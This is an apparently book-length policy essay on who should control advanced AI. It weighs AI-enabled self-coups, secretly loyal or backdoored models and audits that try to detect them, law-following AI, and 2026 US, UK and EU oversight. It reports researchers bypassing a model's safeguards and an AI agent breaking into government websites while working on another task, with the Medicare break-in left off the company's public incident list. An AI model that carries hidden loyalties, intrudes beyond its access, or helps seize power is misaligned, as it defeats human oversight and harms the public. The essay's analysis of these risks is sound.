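Anthropic's two limits concerned what soldiers and spies might do with AI on a government's orders. The officials who give those orders could also use AI to seize power unlawfully, which political scientists call a self-coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI more capable than people would let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, and that established democracies would not be safe. The "who else" argument assumes that somebody can restrain a government's leaders, so it matters whether AI would help those leaders seize power more than it would help the head of a company.

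### Why rulers have needed help

A ruler who breaks the constitution has always needed other people to carry out the orders. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused him money, workers went on strike across the country, and he gave up within five days.

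On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to hold a vote. All 190 present voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party, according to the political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright in Asia Times. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. It credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. But Yoon had loyalists in crucial military commands, and GIGA, a German research institute, thinks a less amateurish attempt might have worked.

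Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, compared self-coups around the world and concluded that their success depends on military backing. Presidents usually have no means of coercion themselves, and nobody is legally bound to obey an unlawful order.

If AI did the soldiers' work, a plan to seize power would depend on fewer independent decisions. Suppose a plan needs 100 officers to obey, and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If copies of one AI model did all 100 jobs, they would share the same training and probably all make the same choice, so the chance would be close to 95%. Real officers are less independent than the example assumes, because they watch one another and tend to join whichever side is winning, and few plans need every officer to obey. Copying also helps prevent a seizure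 of power, since a model that would refuse the order in one post would probably refuse it in all of them.

People who might refuse orders are not a very reliable check on power either. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the leadership replaced him and the army went in.

No army can function without soldiers yet. Davidson and his co-authors think the danger would arise if AI outperformed the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers.

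### AI openly loyal to one leader

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. This could look like ordinary procurement. Armies want equipment that follows the chain of command, and the president is at the top of the American one, so a contract could require AI to carry out the commander-in-chief's orders without specifying that they must be lawful. The leader would not have to replace the whole army. Some past coups needed only a few battalions because the other units stayed in their barracks.

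The same could happen in government offices. A tax inspector who thinks an audit of an opposition donor is improper can object, resign or call a reporter. An AI system trained only to obey the minister would do the audit.

Heads of state are much better placed than chief executives to use openly loyal AI, because they already command the armed forces and can order them to adopt it. A chief executive could use loyal AI to stop depending on employees, which would remove one check on the company, but the company would still have no army. Government custody of AI would make this danger worse. A supplier can refuse to remove a restriction on its models, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, and a government that trains its own models would not face such a refusal.

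### Hidden loyalties

A model has a hidden loyalty if it secretly serves one person or group while appearing to serve its official users. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Hidden loyalties could also spread if AI systems do most of the work of building the next generation of AI, because one disloyal model could pass its loyalty on to systems that no person had tampered with.

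In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. A secret loyalty that stays dormant until a particular moment would probably be harder to find, because the model would behave normally throughout the audit.

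A company chief is better placed than a president to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, at least while companies train the models. A president would need the developer's help, whereas a chief executive might need only a few engineers, or eventually none. This is a good reason for government oversight. The government could require independent auditors to examine the weights and training data of any model that the army or civil service uses. But if the government trained the models instead, the leaders of its project could plant a loyalty, and secrecy rules would limit who could look for it.

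### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A leader might also gain power by having much better AI than everyone else. Companies use new models internally before they release them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that the public typically learned of a new ability three to nine months after it first existed. That delay would matter much more if AI were improving itself in the meantime. Whoever controlled the best system could run very many copies of it to plan strategy, sway public opinion or find weaknesses in rivals' computers, while denying everyone else the same help.

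The company's chief executive would have access to the model first, but would still have to turn that access into power over a state with an army. The head of state already has the army and can demand access to the model, then cite national security to forbid the company to sell it to others. While companies build the models, neither leader has both the model and the army, though the two could conspire. A single government project, which Hadshar and Davidson had already criticised for concentrating power, would put both under the same person.

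Moving AI from companies to the government would therefore take away a company chief's best opportunity, hidden loyalty, but it would give a head of state all three methods. The move might still be worthwhile if heads of state hardly ever attacked their own constitutions.

### How often leaders turn on their constitutions

Coups of all kinds have been common. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026. Of these, 281 were conspiracies that never led to an attempt. The plotters succeeded in 472 of the other 880, or 54%.

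Counts of self-coups vary widely. Pion-Berlin and colleagues identified 31 using an earlier version of the Cline Center's data. In *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024), Goldsmith combined eight international datasets with original research and verified 147 between 1950 and 2022. Chin and Wright count 46 since 1945 by democratically elected leaders alone, a third of them in the past decade. If about 90 countries were democracies during that decade, that is roughly one attempt a year for every 60 democracies.

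Researchers also disagree about how often self-coups succeed. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found that 18 of 21 attempts succeeded in dictatorships but only two of seven in presidential democracies. In Chin and Wright's data, elected leaders succeeded in more than four out of five attempts. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, and different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Both studies include President Trump's attempt to overturn his defeat in the 2020 election. The House impeached Trump over the attack on the Capitol, and the Senate acquitted him.

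These averages exaggerate the risk in a country like the United States, because self-coups rarely happen in long-established democracies. Wealth also seems to protect democracies. *Modernization* (1997), by Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per head was $6,055 in 1985 prices. Democracies above that level survived for a combined 736 years, while 39 of the 69 poorer ones fell.

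Even a perfect record over 736 years doesn't rule out some risk. If rich democracies had a constant yearly chance p of collapsing, the chance of seeing no collapse would be (1 − p)⁷³⁶. This is above 5% as long as p is below about 0.4%, so the data are consistent with a yearly risk of about that size, or about 8% over twenty years. At least one apparent exception has also occurred since 1990. In 2020 V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy, though Hungary's income was well above Argentina's old level.

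### American checks in 2025

V-Dem asks thousands of experts to score countries on hundreds of aspects of democracy. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Three-quarters of the world's people lived in autocracies, and only 7% lived in liberal democracies, which have strong courts and legislatures as well as fair elections. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic.

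The United States was one of them. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem did not class it as a liberal democracy. Its score on V-Dem's main index fell by 24% in one year, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. A comparable fall took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India.

The score for Congress's ability to restrain the president fell furthest, from 0.86 to 0.61 on a scale that ends at 1, reaching its lowest level in more than a century. The score for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues also report that Trump dismissed independent inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside the government, at 17 or more agencies.

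Expert scores are partly opinion. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), by Andrew Little and Anne Meng, found little sign of a worldwide decline in more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. But the dismissals of inspectors general are a matter of record. V-Dem's report found that American elections had held up so far, although its figure rested on the 2024 vote because V-Dem updates that assessment only in election years.

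Congress had nearly all the same legal powers at the end of 2025 as at the beginning, but it had become less willing to use them. Anyone who would trust the government with AI because Congress can check the president is relying on a check that weakened a great deal within a year, which is much less time than a large government project would take to build.

### Why the historical rates may mislead

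The historical rates come from a time when leaders needed soldiers and officials, and AI might remove that need. In the smaller dataset, self-coups succeeded 29% of the time in presidential democracies and 86% of the time in dictatorships. If loyal AI gave an elected president a dictator's odds, the risk of a successful self-coup would triple even if presidents attempted one no more often. But presidents who expected to win would presumably try more often. If attempts also tripled, the risk would be nine times as high.

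The speed of AI progress is another reason for doubt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while people and institutions kept to their old pace. If events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Courts would also struggle to keep up. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against him in 55 days, which is very quick for a constitutional case. If technology were advancing ten times as fast, about 18 months' worth of change would happen in that time.

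The record of past self-coups could also make the risk look too high. Leaders probably attempted them when they expected support, so a leader without support would succeed less often than past success rates suggest. Someone planning a coup with AI would have to rely on systems that might malfunction or be secretly loyal to their developer. Legislators, judges and journalists would also have AI, unless someone kept it from them.

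Company chiefs have a far better record, since none has ever overthrown the government of a rich democracy. But none has ever had the means to, so their record is even weaker evidence of what they would do with superhuman AI.

### Secrecy

Kokotajlo expects that the leaders of the first project to build AGI will keep it secret for months, even while they use it to build more powerful systems. They would fear provoking a public backlash, alerting competitors, or being shut down. A few dozen people would be responsible for making sure the AI was safe, and an equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Much of his worry is that this group would miss signs that the AI itself had dangerous aims. But even if the AI worked as intended, he argues, the group would have unprecedented power and could use the AI to take over the government.

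He also explains why a company would bring in the president, even if its leaders had bad intentions. If they didn't tell the president and an employee exposed the project, the White House might shut it down. A president who already knew would be more likely to treat the employee as a traitor, and could help discredit the employee's report. On this account, telling the president would protect the project rather than add a check on it.

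Kokotajlo once thought openness would make the race between developers worse, but he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects China to find out through spying, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project.

Under his proposal, companies would report what their best internal systems could do and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to them. They would also publish their reasons for thinking the systems safe and let employees criticise those reasons in public. They would not have to publish the models themselves. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, and says he is more confident in the general argument than in any particular policy.

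A commenter replied that openness would not spread power at all, because whoever decides what goals to give a superintelligent AI holds the power. The commenter argued that this will be either the developers or, once the government understands what is happening, the president, and that if the developers tried to set up a democratic process in public, the government would notice and take it over. The commenter is right that publicity cannot restrain anyone by itself. But legislators can restrain the project by withholding money, and judges by issuing orders, only while the people running it still depend on money and on officials who obey judges. Openness gives legislators and judges a chance to act during that period, though they may not use it.

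### AI that obeys the law

American soldiers and civil servants swear an oath to the Constitution, not to the president. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a similar constraint for AI systems. They want developers to design AI that refuses seriously unlawful orders from anyone, rather than "AI henchmen" that obey their users even when that means breaking the law. They are especially concerned about henchmen inside governments, where illegal orders can do the most damage.

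Yoon's attempt shows how law-following AI might work. South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a national emergency but requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. An AI system might have accepted Yoon's claim that there was an emergency, because checking it could require secret intelligence. It should still have refused to stop Assembly members from reaching the chamber to vote.

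Requiring AI to follow the law fails if the leader decides what the law means. In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order making the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive branch employees in their official work. AI that accepted those opinions as authoritative would follow the law in name only, but rejecting them would mean making its own constitutional judgments, which many people would find alarming even when it judged correctly. Waiting for a court to rule is sensible when the question isn't urgent, but a self-coup may be over in a few hours.

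Law-following AI would also do little to stop a leader who changes the law first. Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and used it to pass a new constitution the next year. An AI system could have helped with every vote without breaking a law.

People who control a model's weights can retrain it. A government that held the only copy could train the model to stop obeying the law, and the people who ordered the change might be the only ones who knew. To detect this, outside auditors would have to test the version in use, not one the government supplied for testing.

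### Model constitutions

AI companies also write documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude forbids the model to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. It explains that past seizures of power needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help.

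Considering whether someone is gaining power through a fair process and remains accountable, as well as whether each step is lawful, covers cases that a purely legal test would miss. But it depends more on the model's judgment. A president who sends troops to a city may be stopping a riot or intimidating voters, and a model cannot determine which from a request to plan their transport. Someone could divide a plot into many such requests, each harmless by itself. A model that refused everything that might conceivably be part of a plot would be useless to a legitimate government.

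Anthropic's constitution also applies only to the models Anthropic chooses. The company has said that some of its specialised models do not fully follow it, and any company can rewrite its own rules. Governments can also pressure companies. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, a company that trains its model to refuse to help with a self-coup might lose the government as a customer, even though the government is the customer most able to attempt one. Congress could avoid this by requiring every supplier of military AI to build in the same refusal.

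### Courts, legislatures and whistleblowers

*AI-Enabled Coups* also recommends sharing the strongest systems among several parties, so that no leader has capabilities nobody else can match. Courts and legislatures could use these systems to examine government contracts, search for hidden loyalties and understand what the executive's AI is doing. This is close to Madison's idea of giving each branch the means to resist the others.

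Shared access would fail if the executive controlled the supply of AI. The White House could classify the best model and give Congress an older one, or cut off access during an emergency. V-Dem's findings suggest that a legislature might also not use its AI tools, because members of the president's party often do not want to investigate. A court could use excellent AI to prove that an order is illegal, but it would still need somebody to enforce its ruling.

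Davidson and his co-authors also propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If each of three suppliers had an independent 5% chance of delivering a model with a hidden loyalty, the chance that all three did so would be one in 8,000. Using several suppliers protects well against a dishonest company chief, but much less against a head of state, who can make the same demand of all three.

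Someone inside the project may be the only person able to raise the alarm. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of leading AI companies who report catastrophic risks. People inside a government project would be harder to protect, because they could go to prison for telling the public. American intelligence employees are supposed to take serious complaints to an inspector general, who can pass them to Congress. A president who can dismiss the inspectors general can block a complaint before it reaches Congress. Nord and colleagues report that Trump also fired the head of the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that protects other federal whistleblowers.

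If a project replaced most of its staff with AI, its developers could train the AI to report serious abuses. But a mistaken report could wreck an innocent person's career or expose a legitimate secret operation. The AI would also need to send its reports to someone outside the chain of command, such as a judge or a bipartisan committee, whom the president could not dismiss or keep from receiving them.

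## Government oversight of privately built AI in 2026

If companies build and run AI models while officials can inspect the models and block their release, no single institution has to control both the strongest AI and the army. The American government tried several versions of this arrangement in 2026. Most were voluntary. When the government did compel companies, it used export laws that Congress had not written with AI in mind.

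### The June order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computers. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The process is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

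BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft of the order would have allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the signed order as voluntary in form, but also as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

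The NSA has the skills to assess AI models, but it faces the same conflict of interest as it does over software flaws. If a model is very good at finding weaknesses, the NSA would have to assess the danger but might also want to use the model.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the process works, because the framework that sets out its details has not been published. On 9 September more than two dozen groups, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted the standards and procedures made public. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller ones. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports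 that the White House went over the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using two new models. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model for cybersecurity work, and Fable 5 made similar abilities available to the public. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

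Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports Anthropic's explanation that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, then trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

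The government let Mythos return in stages, first to about 100 American organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Meanwhile, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it only to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

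Fable probably came back with better safeguards, so the intervention may have done some good. But Anthropic had no hearing beforehand, and there was no published standard for getting the models back. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). The intervention also made the voluntary process look less voluntary, because a company that had watched a competitor lose its best products for 18 days would think carefully before refusing a request to delay its own.

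### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the one-page document's four layers of protection:

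- controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports

Trump called these commitments "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord does not call for Congress to make them law now, but says this may make sense "over time". In October, Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but nothing the government had released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

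On 3 December the White House announced a timetable for the companies that signed an AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. By then they must also announce how they will monitor their models, including for unexpected access to other computer systems. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have board committees review compliance by the same date.

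These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor found anything wrong. Onora O'Neill argued that audits should give non-experts something to judge from. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the accord sends the auditors' reports to the companies' own directors and to no public authority. He also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned managers about poor monitoring of new models during testing, and that the managers told them the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. An internal team that reported to the board could take such a warning directly to the directors, but they also want the company to release its products on time.

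### Two bills

The FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress, would give the government a formal power to stop a model. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July. In October *Politico* published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The two proposals define catastrophe similarly but differ over who decides that one is imminent.

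| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Harm that must be imminent | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Auditors | Need a government licence | Register with the government, which does not license them |
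| Other federal agencies | Cannot restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk | Cannot suspend a model |
| State laws | Overrides rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides rules on the same subjects |

According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without notice if the danger were too imminent to allow it. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Under Anthropic's draft, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, Commerce officials who found that a model posed an imminent risk would have to persuade a judge before they could stop it.

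The difference would have mattered in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, a secretary willing to make the necessary finding could have issued an 18-day order that ended before any court ruled on it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government might well have lost, because it would have had to show a judge that Fable threatened a catastrophe even though weaker models could apparently find the same flaws.

Some invented figures show what each approach risks. Suppose a judge takes five days to decide and always decides correctly. Suspending a harmless model costs $20 million a day, so a mistaken 45-day order costs $900 million. Leaving a truly dangerous model running for five days carries a 10% chance of a $50 billion disaster, an expected loss of $5 billion. If p is the chance that officials are right about the danger, the two approaches cost the same when:

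5p = 0.9(1 − p), so p = 0.9 ÷ 5.9, or about 15%

Given these figures, officials should have the power to act first even if they are wrong five times out of six, provided their mistakes are honest. The calculation does not apply to an official who wants to punish a company, because that official would choose the target for reasons unrelated to danger.

In comments that appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock judges Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but says that someone who takes safety seriously might still want weaker shutdown powers if they did not trust the executive branch. Nathan Calvin, another critic, objects that the draft lists harm to the developer as something the judge should consider before a suspension, but lists nothing on the other side. He also thinks it would stop state courts from suspending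 dangerous models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic told Reuters the bill follows a framework it published in June. Anthropic's preference for a judge is unsurprising, since the company would be subject to the law it drafted and the government had already shut off its models once.

Both bills let the government stop a model only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants officials to be able to make companies fix problems earlier. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would require auditors to report to the company and the government at least every six months. The largest developers would have to give auditors unredacted records and access to staff, and answer their recommendations within 14 days. But the penalties in that part of the bill are for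 failings such as refusing access or not reporting, so a company could apparently reject an auditor's advice without breaking those rules.

Licensing gives the government some power over bad auditors. Without it, Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. But the FRONTIER Act would weaken another incentive to audit carefully, because it would protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their own wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would issue the licences. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry, so the system would get some scrutiny from outside the executive branch.

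Neither bill had become law by early December. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators had drafted a separate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Talks on that bill had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November, Trahan revised her proposal to let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*).

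Sanders's bill will lapse in January, as will any other bill that has not passed by then. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to join them.

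### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests models but cannot license or block them. It has no legal power to demand access, so it depends on agreements with the companies. This limits what it can do about a dangerous model, but also leaves it very little power to abuse.

The European Union relies on legal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, poses a systemic risk. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to fix a problem or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,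 whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Companies whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Act does not require a licence before release, so a company can sell a new model until the European Commission finds a reason to act. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission has no power over the uses that would matter most if the danger came from a government.

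Cooperation has also mattered in Europe so far. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed that it had an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The Commission's powers to compel a developer began only two months later.

### What governments found and missed

The British institute's tests of an early version of Mythos show what government experts can learn. In April 2026 the institute reported that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the whole attack, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company.

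Anthropic had already announced that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, so the government did not discover the danger first. But a company may exaggerate its product's abilities to impress investors or play them down to avoid regulation. The institute had less reason to do either, and it could give the same test to several companies' models. Its testing is good evidence for a modest form of the epistemic case, in which a government checks what companies say and does not need to own a model to do so.

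Governments can miss incidents involving privately built AI, as a case in Australia shows. In June, an OpenAI agent (software that carries out tasks without constant supervision) broke into the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of the break-in in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later, OpenAI published a list of incidents that omitted this one.

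A law requiring prompt reporting would have shortened the delay between August and September, but not the one between June and August, when OpenAI itself did not know. The FRONTIER Act would make companies report a loss of control to the US Commerce Department, but the victim in this case was the Australian government, which would still have to wait for somebody to pass the report on.

OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites belonging to the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI had not noticed the intrusions. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them, just as Amazon's researchers had found the way around Fable's safeguards. Governments therefore do better when they can learn from outsiders as well as their own experts, and classified tests make this harder.

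Tests before release can also miss what a model does in situations the testers didn't set up. The British institute measured what Mythos could do when researchers asked it to attack a network. The Medicare case concerned what an agent did while working on something else, possibly in circumstances that no tester had thought of. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

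### The danger of discretion

Dwarkesh Patel worries more about how officials might use the power to judge AI models than about what they might miss. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "mass persuasion risk" can mean whatever a government wants. A president could ban models that refuse to help with surveillance, or call a model manipulative for criticising the administration's tariffs and forbid its release.

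The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this objection by requiring a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An official could not honestly claim that a chatbot's opinion of tariffs poses such a risk. But the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its developer or user", and the user may be the government. If the army relied on a model that refused to fire without human approval, the commerce secretary could argue that the refusal put lives at risk. The definition also excludes lawful federal activity, so the government would not have to treat its own use of AI as a catastrophic risk.

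The June order has no such public definition. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, welcomed its rejection of licensing but objected that it does not specify what makes a model "covered" and gives officials a say over which partners get early access. Brown's *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?* quotes his warning that this could lead to "potential weaponization against companies" in conflict with the administration. He said this before the government chose which organisations could use Mythos. His concern looks more serious now that Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, is one of the four leaders of Trump's task force.

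Even without an AI law, officials have power over AI companies. The Pentagon used procurement law to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend its models. Patel himself points out that the federal government also controls permits for new power stations, enforces competition law and has contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. A law with a clear threshold, a time limit and a hearing could give officials less freedom than they have now, but only if it replaced these older powers.

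Neither bill would do this completely. The FRONTIER Act would prevent officials from using other laws against a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but they could say that an export order had a different purpose. Anthropic's draft would prevent that by barring every other agency from suspending a model for any reason. This would protect companies better against a hostile president, but would also make it harder for an honest one to act.

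Bullock argues for federal regulation because he thinks the federal government is the only body "that can realistically be entrusted" with very complex, high-stakes national security work. States have far less money and expertise, he writes. He wants the federal government to start building its expertise now, since this will take years. But he admits that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who would run the system, has generally seemed sceptical about AI safety. The department's size will not help much if Lutnick has no interest in the problem.

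### The cost of waiting

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He argues that if the government gets no new powers until somebody designs a safe way to limit them, as a reader persuaded by Patel might prefer, it may never get them.

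He argues that restraint is feasible at present because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Governments could track the chips, move them into monitored buildings and ban training runs above a certain size. Rival countries would have to verify one another's compliance.

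Running a trained model takes only a few chips, so governments would find a dangerous model much harder to control after training. They could not easily prove to one another that they had deleted every copy. Barnett considers releasing a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government could later reduce AI companies' political influence.

Better training methods could also make the chips easier to hide by reducing the number needed. The computing power required to reach a given level of ability falls each year by a factor of 3 to 60, depending on the estimate. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today. Training it equally fast with 10 chips would become possible in a little over six years at the slowest rate and about 20 months at the fastest.

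Improvements in training efficiency are a problem for the FRONTIER Act, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency improved threefold in a year, a developer could match a model at that threshold with a third as many operations, and the new model would fall outside the bill. The under secretary could raise the threshold, but the bill's summary mentions no power to lower it. Barnett's reasoning suggests that the under secretary should have that power too.

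Barnett's plan would itself create powers that a government could abuse. It would restrict some AI research, and he suggests that governments might track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Bostrom's proposal to build a surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off raised a similar concern, though governments would watch far fewer people under Barnett's plan.

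Patel's and Barnett's arguments are easiest to reconcile on chips. A register of large data centres would help keep it possible to restrain AI development later, without letting an official decide what a model may say about tariffs. A general power to approve or reject models would give officials much more discretion, and Congress could postpone granting it without losing track of the hardware. But if a dangerous model is only months away, as some people in the industry believe, a register alone would come too late.

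### Whom the public trusts

Americans do not clearly prefer either government or corporate control of AI. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. About 62% had little or no confidence in the government, and 59% had little or no confidence in the companies. The two questions were about different tasks, so the three-point gap does not show that people would rather leave companies unregulated.

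In March 2025, Pew asked 3,605 American adults whether they trusted their country to regulate the use of AI effectively. About 44% did and 47% did not. Two months after a Republican president took office, 54% of Republicans trusted the country to do this, compared with 36% of Democrats.

Both surveys predate the suspension of Anthropic's models, the September accord and the Medicare breach, so opinion may have changed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November 2026 exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This result shows how much voters care about the subject, but it doesn't show whom they want in charge of it.
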